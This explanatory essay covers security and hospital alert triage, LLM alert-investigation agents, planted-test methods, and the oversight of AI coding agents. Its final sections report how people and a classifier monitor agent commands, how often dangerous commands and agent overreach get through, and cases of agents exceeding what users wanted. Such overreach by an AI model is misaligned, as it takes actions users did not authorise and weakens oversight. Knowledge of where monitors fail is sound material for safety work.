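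### AACT, a filter that copies analysts

Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, has run such a filter, called AACT, on live alerts (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, 2025). When a Sophos analyst thinks an alert deserves attention, she adds it to an "investigation", a case that Sophos sends to the customer. AACT predicts whether she will do so.

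AACT relies mainly on counts of past decisions. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts investigated alerts of the same category over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and for all customers. It does the same for the users and machines named in the alert and keeps the highest rate, because a machine with one serious problem may well have another. It also uses the time since the category last appeared at that customer, and a few fixed facts such as how late in an attack the behaviour usually occurs. A model of many small decision trees combines these into a score between 0 and 1.

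AACT closes alerts with low scores and ranks the rest, showing the analyst each score and the main factors behind it. The counts update within five minutes, so scores can change during an attack without anyone retraining the model. Each customer's own counts affect the score more than the counts for all customers. An alert that a noisy network produces every day may be alarming on a quiet one.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. Sophos estimated that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. In the company's earlier test data, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If that share also held over the six months, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts. Turcotte and colleagues put this at less than one a week per customer.

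An attack can still be caught when one of its alerts is missed, because one intruder often sets off several. Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases, the same security event had also produced alerts that AACT passed on. They can know this only about the misses that were discovered, through the sample or a later report.

They also compared AACT with a much simpler baseline, which ranks alert categories by how often analysts investigate them. On public data from simulated attacks, with both set to remove 95.45% of alerts, AACT wrongly closed 9.0% of the attack alerts and the baseline 12.4%. Most of the benefit on that data came from knowing which categories usually matter.

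In the same test, an earlier system called DeepCASE appeared to miss 33% of attack alerts. DeepCASE groups similar sequences of alerts so that analysts can label a whole group at once, and it does not score alerts that resemble no known group. Most of the apparent misses were these unscored alerts, which in practice would go to an analyst. DeepCASE caught 93.2% of the attack alerts it scored, a slightly higher share than AACT caught overall, but it removed fewer alerts.

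### When the analysts were wrong

Sophos labels an alert benign as soon as an analyst closes it without an investigation, so the labels don't distinguish careful dismissals from careless ones. AACT missed two incidents completely, both because of analysts' wrong labels.

These mistakes also distort the reported miss rate. Suppose analysts investigate eight of 20 real alerts and wrongly dismiss the other 12. A filter trained on their decisions closes those 12 and one of the eight. Its miss rate measured against the analysts' decisions is one in eight, or 12.5%, but it closed 13 of the 20 real alerts, or 65%. AACT's 1.36% is also a share of the alerts that analysts would have investigated, so it could have missed a larger share of real attacks.

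Mistakes in a filter's training data do more harm when they follow a pattern. If tired analysts dismiss a third of real alerts at random, the investigation rate for each serious category falls by a third but probably stays well above the rate for harmless ones, so the filter would keep passing those alerts on and could be more consistent than the people it learned from. If the whole team wrongly believes that one type of alert is harmless, they never investigate it and the filter closes every alert of that type. Of the three doctors who overrode the same warfarin alert, the one who didn't read it would add noise to the training data, while the one who believed that a short course of the antibiotic was safe would do more harm if her colleagues shared that belief.

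A filter also makes a shared mistake harder to notice, because people stop seeing the alerts that might reveal it. A filter trained on its own decisions could even reinforce the mistake. To prevent this, Sophos does not use alerts that AACT closed for later training, and it gets fresh labels from the sample that it sends to analysts.

#### Better labels

Turcotte and colleagues reply that customers report most mislabelled alerts, so the labels are usually right by the time the model trains on them. Customers can report an unnecessary investigation because Sophos sends it to them, but they are much less likely to hear about an alert that an analyst wrongly closed. Turcotte and colleagues also propose giving more weight to experienced analysts' labels, and to categories that several analysts have labelled the same way. Both would reduce the effect of individual slips, but analysts can also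 agree on a label because they share a mistaken belief.

Another reply is to train only on alerts that somebody properly investigated. For *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset from several thousand investigations in working SOCs. It records each analyst's steps, the results of each search and the final outcome, including why a false alert was false. These labels are more trustworthy than those from quick clicks. But analysts choose what to investigate, so the dataset may contain few of the alerts they habitually ignore, which is where any mistake they share would be.

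A team could also ask experts to relabel old alerts without seeing the original decisions. This is the most direct remedy for shared mistakes, provided that the experts don't hold the same beliefs, but it takes a lot of their time because real alerts are rare. In the example, 1,000 alerts chosen at random would include only two real ones. Labelling groups of similar alerts, as DeepCASE does, takes much less time, but one wrong label then affects the whole group.

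### Drug allergy alerts and the record of earlier doses

In hospitals, the record of dismissed alerts may contain almost no useful information for training a filter. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied the 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a 1,306-bed hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of the alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% of those for milder ones. A filter trained on these overrides would learn to dismiss nearly every alert.

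The reasons prescribers selected would not help much either. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

Masud and colleagues instead checked whether the patient in each allergy alert had received the drug before. The patient had received it in 70% of alerts. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy, which suggests the patient could tolerate it. The researchers conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts safely.

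The lower figure is much easier to defend. The other 18% of alerts concerned patients whose only earlier doses came before anyone recorded the allergy, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction. Even a dose given after the allergy was recorded doesn't prove tolerance, because the researchers did not check what happened to the patients afterwards. Masud and colleagues note that prescribers may also have given the drug again out of habit. The study was retrospective and nobody switched off any alerts, so the effect of doing so on patients is unknown.

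Still, the approach has an advantage over learning from overrides, which show only what the doctor did with the alert. Administration records show what happened to the patient, and a researcher could check them for reactions.

### Language models that investigate alerts

AACT scores an alert without looking for new evidence. Newer systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do some of a tier 1 analyst's work by searching logs and looking up users and machines before reaching a verdict.

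CORTEX divides this work among several AI agents. One agent decides which checks an alert needs, others run them, and a final agent writes a report with a verdict. One check looks at whether the same person logged in from places more than 500 miles apart in too little time to travel between them. CORTEX escalates the alert if any check finds a reason to.

Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single agent that could use the same tools. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number between 0 and 1, of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the single agent. The reported false positive rate was 14.2% for CORTEX and 24.9% for the single agent. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, more than three times as long as the single agent.

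A false positive rate of 14.2% would leave about 1,400 false alerts a day in the example, nearly three times as many as the filter in that example leaves. The paper's definition of the rate is confusing because, read literally, it covers alerts that the system wrongly judged to need no action, which are usually called false negatives. The main results do not include the share of actionable alerts that CORTEX caught, so they do not show how many attacks it would miss. Wei and colleagues tested it on past investigations and did not measure how much work it saved in a live SOC.

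#### Why language models close real alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* looks at misses much more closely. It tested five ways of organising a language model's investigation, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts chosen from replayed recordings of activity on a simulated company network. Of these alerts, 225 came from an attack. The best method missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

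Many of these misses followed searches that found nothing. One approach, which chose each search after seeing the result of the previous one, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched for the wrong address or hour, but the models often treated it as a reason to close the alert.

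Asking a model to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. One approach corrected 16 verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Most approaches also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody checks an alert again once it is closed.

The researchers built a system called AIDA to address these faults. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges that verdict. A third makes the decision and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

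It wrongly escalated only about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, it would leave roughly 117 false alerts a day in the example, and about 14% of the escalated alerts would be real.

That estimate is probably optimistic, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of scanning. Of the other five, AIDA missed all three from another kind of scan and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights, the kind an analyst would most want to see. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same simulated attack. AIDA did nearly as well on a second simulated attack, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts, but that is a small sample.

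The debate between agents may matter less than the design suggests. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. The best of the five original approaches scored 0.744 on the full set, so much of the gain seems to come from how the first agent gathers and records evidence, including an instruction to treat a search that finds nothing as inconclusive. The choice of model mattered much more. With the same procedure, one small model matched GPT-4.1's result and another scored 0.098.

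GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its 40% miss rate is weak evidence about current models. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 135 triage scenarios and 25 deeper investigations. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly outperformed older ones, especially on complex tasks, but still made many mistakes.

### Simulated attacks and real queues

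Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 records on AI for alert screening, 87 of them core studies, and found that only a small subset had tested a system in a working SOC. Many of the others used public datasets, some of them old, including one from 2017. Few studies of filters in production tested whether an attacker could disguise an attack so that the filter would close the resulting alerts. Turcotte and colleagues think this risk is low for AACT, because an attacker would have to trick analysts into repeatedly labelling similar activity as harmless.

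The public test of AACT and the tests of AIDA also share a data source, simulations from the Austrian Institute of Technology. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) used the same source in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They tested a language-model workflow on logs from two half-hour periods and one invented alert that read "Suspicious behaviour", and they acknowledge the lack of real-world data in their field. The correct label for each simulated alert is known, which makes scoring easy but leaves out human error. When Turcotte and colleagues tested AACT on this data, they assumed that an analyst labelled every alert correctly within 16 minutes.

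Success on this data also depends on what information the filter receives. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 1.59 million of the institute's simulated alerts, in which a security language model chose a quarter of the alert groups for review. It kept only 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks, while a ranking based only on alert counts kept 42.4% and choosing at random would have kept about 25%. The model was given only the name of the rule and rough counts, whereas AACT had past decisions and AIDA could search for evidence. This probably explains much of the difference between their results and this one.

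### Do analysts check the software's verdicts?

A filter that passes an alert on can also show the analyst its verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have measured how this changes analysts' decisions. The best evidence is in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), a randomised trial of a Microsoft AI agent run by Bono, a Microsoft employee. The agent classifies emails that staff have reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or install malware).

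Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first. The third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Experts had already classified the emails, and the agent had made no mistakes on them, so Bono created errors by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email falsely shown as cleared by the agent and one harmless email falsely shown as flagged by it.

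| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who were right, with verdicts | Analysts who were right, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 54% | 83% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email, compared with 17% of those working without AI. The order of the queue may explain part of the gap, because the analysts with AI reached this email late, among harmless ones.

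The analysts had reason to follow the agent, however. They had been told that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time. Among 20 emails the agent cleared, one of them malicious (the mix in the experiment), analysts with AI raised about four fewer false alarms and missed 0.29 more malicious emails on average. That is a good trade if missing a malicious email is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

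Bono concludes that analysts did not uncritically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because they accepted the wrong ones about as often as analysts without AI made the same mistake. The evidence for this is weak. Each analyst saw only one email that the agent wrongly called malicious, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

The analysts with AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This is the gain if the agent makes no mistakes and nobody reviews the emails it clears. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue, and the rest from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

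Microsoft's product automatically closes emails that the agent judges not malicious. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent, so their review adds little. But analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught the malicious email 54% of the time, and automatic closing would miss all of those emails. Whether their review is worth the time depends on how often the agent makes this mistake.

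For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers worked as analysts at a university SOC for 14 months and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence on alerts and drafts reports. During the last four months, experienced analysts could choose whether to use it, and they reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports on those alerts. Based partly on analysts' recollections of how long the work took by hand, the researchers estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time.

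Banstola and colleagues think analysts adopted the assistant mainly because its work was easy to check. It presented evidence in the same format that analysts used, and later included screenshots of the pages it had consulted. But the researchers did not independently measure whether its verdicts were right. An analyst who pasted in the report unread would have counted as reusing its output, just like one who examined every screenshot.

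## How can a team find out what it missed?

A team can recheck a random sample of the alerts it closed, plant fake threats and count how many it catches, or trace known harm back to see whether there was a warning. Each method finds only some of the misses, so a team that uses only one will probably underestimate the total.

Misses are much harder to notice than false alerts. An analyst who investigates a false alert usually learns that it was false, and a doctor can complain about a useless pop-up the same day. When someone wrongly dismisses an alert, or the software never raises one, nothing happens at first. The mistake comes to light only if it leads to harm and someone traces the harm back to it. Managers who rely on complaints will hear a lot about false alerts and very little about misses, which makes it tempting to cut too many alerts.

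### Checking a random sample

In a random check, an experienced analyst reinvestigates a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict, and counts those that should have been escalated. This works well when mistakes are common. In the intensive care study at Brigham and Women's Hospital, pharmacists judged about 18% of overrides inappropriate. A random sample of 300 of those overrides would contain about 55 inappropriate ones, enough to estimate the true rate at roughly 14% to 23%.

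Real attacks among closed alerts are so rare that most samples will contain none. A clean sample still sets a limit on how many there could be. If a share p of the closed alerts are real, the chance that n randomly chosen alerts are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

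p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 10%.

In the earlier SOC example, a filter closed about 9,500 of the day's 10,000 alerts. If an analyst checks a sample of 300 closed alerts and finds no real ones, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closed alerts, or 95, are real. Only 20 real alerts arrived that day, so the team cannot rule out that the filter closed all of them. If the filter had closed 12 of the 20, a sample of 300 would include none of them about two times in three.

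Larger samples quickly take too much time. Checking 300 alerts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. To confirm that the filter closes less than 2% of real alerts, the limit that Ndichu and colleagues call typical, the team would need to check about 71,000 alerts without finding a real one, which would take nearly 12,000 hours. Checking 30 alerts a day for 100 days without finding a real one would lower the upper bound on real alerts closed to about 9.5 a day, still almost half of those that arrive.

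The figure of 95 is an upper limit and a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, warns that such limits can backfire when used in later calculations. It recommends a Bayesian estimate, which combines the sample with what is already known. Assuming no prior knowledge does not work well, because the standard ways to represent ignorance give different answers. Two common ones put the number of real alerts among the 9,500 at about 31 and about 16. A team that knows it usually gets about 20 real alerts a day, and catches most of them, would get a much lower estimate. But that knowledge comes from attacks the team noticed, so the estimate may be too low.

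A team can find more misses per hour by focusing its review on the closed alerts that scored closest to the filter's threshold. It should still check some low-scoring alerts, ideally with a reviewer from outside the team, because any mistake the whole team shares would be among them.

Random checks are even less practical for items that never raised an alert. In the hospital example, the software missed 10 dangerous orders among nearly 95,000 that raised no alert, so a reviewer would have to read about 9,500 orders on average to find one of them.

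### Planting tests

Planted tests avoid the problem of this rarity because the testers know where the threats are. If a team catches 18 of 20 planted attacks, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. This estimate is rough, but it requires only 20 tests instead of thousands of checks. It applies to real attacks only if they are about as hard to notice as the planted ones.

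Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn at once whether they caught it, and at many airports those who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before screening again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images.

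Screeners can recognize some of the images as planted. They told the researchers about items in impossible positions and threats where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, they judged 34% unrealistic. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags. These screeners were looking for flaws, so they may have noticed more than they would have on a shift.

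Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate is probably higher than the share of real threats screeners would catch. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others, so unrealistic images can explain only part of any gap. But a real bomb may be harder to recognise than any stored image, and the study could not measure that.

The people who run the tests can also make the results unreliable. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through checkpoints with guns and simulated bombs. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, covers about 12,000 of these tests from fiscal year 2017, some run by airport staff and others by headquarters staff. GAO concluded that the TSA office in charge could not ensure the quality of the results. The detection rates are classified. Another TSA office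 submitted nine weaknesses found in its own tests to a process meant to fix them, but the agency had not formally resolved any by September 2018.

#### Staged attacks and fictitious patients

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that inserts staged attacks into the traffic a SOC monitors and compares the analysts' reports with what it inserted. The researchers tested it with 124 students, who worked in 63 small groups on a university SOC's system. Each group had 50 minutes to search recorded traffic containing two staged attacks. One attack raised several high-priority alerts and the other raised one.

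Some groups saw alerts from the software's default rules. For the others, the researchers had switched off 2,753 rules about matters such as chat programs, none of which reacted to either attack. With the default rules, 57% of groups reported at least one attack, compared with 71% of groups with fewer rules, a difference that could be due to chance. Switching off rules had a larger effect on the attack that triggered a single alert, roughly tripling the odds that a group would report it (p = 0.03). Both sets of groups had the same attacks to find, so this result is some of the most direct evidence that irrelevant alerts hide real ones.

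The students had been told that at least one attack was coming and could earn extra credit for finding an attacker. Professional analysts are more skilled, but on an ordinary shift they have less reason to expect an attack. A SOC that wants to know how its analysts perform on such a shift should not announce the test.

Planted tests in hospitals mostly check the software. The Leapfrog Group, a patient safety organisation, gives each hospital 10 to 14 fictitious patients and a set of dangerous orders. Prescribers enter the orders and record any warning that appears. Each hospital gets a slightly different version to prevent gaming. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026), Co, Strasberg and colleagues found that one commercial drug database scored 94% with every alert switched on. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged 61.1% in 2017 and 68.8%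 in 2019. In 2018 they got warnings for 81% of the orders that could have killed a patient.

Hospitals had presumably turned off some of the missing alerts on purpose. The score is the share of dangerous orders that set off an alert, so a hospital could raise it by turning every alert back on, however many false alerts its doctors then received. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells the database, and that company benefits from the conclusion that hospitals' settings are to blame. The test also does not show whether doctors would heed the alerts. Testing that would mean planting dangerous orders among real ones, which could harm a patient.

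### How planted tests change behaviour

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues showed with simulated baggage searches. Planted tests make targets less rare, so they may improve the performance they are meant to measure.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched screens of letters for a rare target. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 screens that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. The added screens helped even when nobody told the students which ones were tests, so they seem to work mainly by making targets feel more common. Feedback also helped, particularly with targets that the researchers seldom planted.

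The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When students searched for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of them, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the tests. If the same happens in a SOC, planting only phishing emails would make analysts better at catching phishing but not at noticing a stolen password, so test results would improve more than the team's overall performance.

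The gain may also come with more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways to use the same amount of readers' time in simulated breast screening. Either two people read every image, or one person read every image along with many planted ones, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic images, the planted images raised both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that readers had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots, and did not recommend a clinical trial.

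Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and also found that people become more reluctant to report targets when targets are rare, but not clearly worse at telling them from other items. Planted tests probably reverse this reluctance, which is like lowering a detector's threshold. Becker and colleagues may have seen few false alarms because a T is hard to confuse with anything else once a person looks straight at it, but security alerts are much more ambiguous.

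Caruso and colleagues also found that people became even more reluctant when they received feedback after every item. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people how rare targets are. Feedback on planted tests has the opposite effect because it reminds people that targets exist. A team has to keep testing to keep this benefit, since research cited by Chen and Howe found that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen items.

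### Working back from harm

The third method starts from a patient who was harmed or a network that was breached. Investigators check whether the software raised an alert that could have prevented the harm and, if it did, whether someone dismissed the alert or nobody opened it. Each of these failures calls for a different remedy. This method needs no assumptions about what a threat looks like, so it can uncover failures that nobody would have thought to test for.

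To find out what it missed, a team has to know that harm occurred, and many organisations do not. The inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded harm events that its reviewers had already identified among hospitalised Medicare patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, the hospitals had missed 49% of the 299 events traced among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often did not consider the event to be harm, or that recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record.

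A hospital that starts from its incident reports may therefore begin with only half the cases. It would find more by reviewing randomly chosen patient records for harm, as the inspector general's reviewers did. But much of that harm has nothing to do with alerts, and the inspector general had earlier judged only 43% of it preventable. Hindsight bias is a risk here too. Mixing in the records of similar, unharmed patients and hiding the outcomes from reviewers would reduce it.

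Security teams have the same problem with attacks that nobody notices. The 11 successful attacks known at NCSA, for example, don't include any that went unnoticed.

### What to record

These four measures would help a team separate good dismissals from misses:

- Precision for each type of alert, because an average can hide one useless rule that produces most of the false alerts, or one valuable rule that seldom fires.
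- Time to response for each level of urgency, including alerts that nobody has opened yet. If a team leaves these out, its average can improve while the queue grows.
- The rate of wrong dismissals, from random checks by someone who does not know the first verdict. Repeating the checks in the same way over several months would also provide the data for the measure of alert fatigue that Ray and colleagues propose, a sustained fall in appropriate responses.
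- Misses found by each method, listed separately, with the number of items checked or tests planted. The overlap between lists helps to estimate how many misses are still unknown. Suppose record reviews find 20 wrong dismissals and incident reports find 15, with five on both lists. The incident reports picked up a quarter of the 20, so their 15 may be about a quarter of the total, which would be 60. If both methods mostly find the obvious cases, the real total is higher.

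## What does this show about flagging AI output for human review?

The arithmetic that makes most drug and security alerts false also applies to AI output, and people who must approve an AI agent's actions one at a time approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones. In a large experiment, paid testers stopped only 14% of the dangerous commands. Unlike a prescription or a break-in, AI output can often be rerun, tested or undone by software, so a false flag need not take anyone's time. But the program that checks the output may make the same mistakes as the program that produced it.

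An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. Agents write code, analyse data and run experiments, and a team can easily start more of them than its members can keep up with. Many teams therefore screen the agents' results automatically, for example with a test, a classifier or a second model told to look for errors. The screening flags some results for people to review, and the rest go through unread.

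### A week of flagged results

Suppose a team's agents produce 1,000 results a week, 50 of them seriously flawed, and the flagger has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. It flags 40 of the flawed results and misses the other 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound results, so reviewers get 135 flags a week. Its precision is about 30%, nearly twice that of the drug alerts at Erlangen.

If a proper review takes two hours, checking every flag takes 270 hours a week, or about seven full-time reviewers, compared with 50 to read everything. A team with two reviewers can check only 40 of the 135 flags. If they choose at random, they will find about 12 flawed results and leave 28 flawed and 67 sound ones unchecked. If the team uses those 95 anyway, 38 flawed results get through that week, counting the 10 that were never flagged. If it holds them for later review, the queue grows by 95 every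 week, and most of the results in it are sound.

Now suppose the agents improve until only one result in 1,000 is flawed.

| | 50 flawed in 1,000 | 1 flawed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a week | 135 | about 101 |
| Hours of review | 270 | about 200 |
| Precision | 30% | 0.8% |
| Hours of review per flawed result found | about 7 | about 250 |

The number of flaws has fallen by 98%, but the review work has fallen by only a quarter because nearly all the remaining flags come from sound results. A reviewer who checks 20 flags a week would find a flawed result about once every six weeks. She would reasonably expect the next flag to be false, and a two-hour check could easily shrink to ten minutes.

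The first team is short of reviewers, so it should hire more or rank its flags. The second team's flags are usually wrong, so extra reviewers would help little, and more people would learn to expect false flags. By the break-even formula, the second team's flagger is worth having only if a flawed result that slips through does more harm than about 250 hours of wasted work, compared with about five hours for the first team. A flagger that was worth having can therefore stop being worth having when the agents improve, even if the flagger itself stays the same.

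### Permission prompts in coding agents

The best data on how people respond to requests for review come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. The agent waits for an answer, as clinical software does at a hard stop, but the user can answer with one keypress. Permission prompts appear for whole classes of action, whereas a drug alert appears only when software has found something suspicious. The prompts' precision is therefore the base rate of dangerous actions in those classes, which is presumably very low.

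Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), it gives a figure of 97% and takes this as a sign that many users click through without reviewing each command.

A high approval rate, like a high override rate, does not show that people are careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad suggestions. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they do push back on some requests. But a user may reject a plan because she wants the work done differently, and a routine command gives her much less to disagree with.

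Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules amount to much the same thing, such as allowing any Python program. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. These users are suppressing their own alerts, and more crudely than a SOC suppresses a noisy rule, because allowing every Python program removes the prompt for a script that deletes a database as well as for a harmless one.

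#### The planted command

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier it had built to replace the prompts.

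| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alert fatigue in the strict sense of a decline in proper responses from an earlier baseline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compared different people. Unless the command's position was random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. All the earlier prompts were harmless, so learned distrust and desensitisation could both explain the decline, and the experiment can't separate them.

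The decline also explains very little of the failure. If testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, so fewer prompts per session would not have made them good reviewers.

The conditions probably made the testers look worse than developers at work. The testers were in an artificial environment where nothing could do real damage, while a developer whose own files are at stake has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic also sells the product, and the result supports a change that lets its agent run longer without interruption. Still, even if developers at work caught four times the testers' 13.6%, they would catch 54%, well below 89%.

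In the table, the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Commands that the classifier labeled harmless seem to have looked harmless to people as well. Having one of these testers review the commands the classifier didn't flag would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

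### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic released auto mode, its replacement for the prompts, as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions.

Auto mode sorts actions by how much damage they could do. Reading and searching files needs no check. Edits inside the project also need no check, because version control can undo them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which is a language model. Broad rules the user wrote earlier, such as the one allowing every Python program, do not apply in this mode.

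The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second rechecks whatever the first blocked, this time with written-out reasoning. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

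| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage caught. Filters in security operations are typically allowed to lose only 2%. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

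If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the first stage would block about 850 harmless actions for each dangerous one. The full classifier would block about 40, so its precision would still be only 2%. That would be a miserable rate for a human reviewer, but the block goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way to do the task, so a false block usually just means the agent has to retry. In the break-even formula, c is therefore close to zero, and a detector with 2% precision is well worth running.

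Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If false blocks were independent, the chance of wrongly blocking three given actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. They aren't independent, because an agent may keep retrying a harmless action that the classifier wrongly blocks. Even so, a prompt that follows three blocks is much more likely to involve a real problem than a prompt shown for every command.

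#### What the classifier gets wrong

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) may not have meant the agent to overwrite the project's history. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

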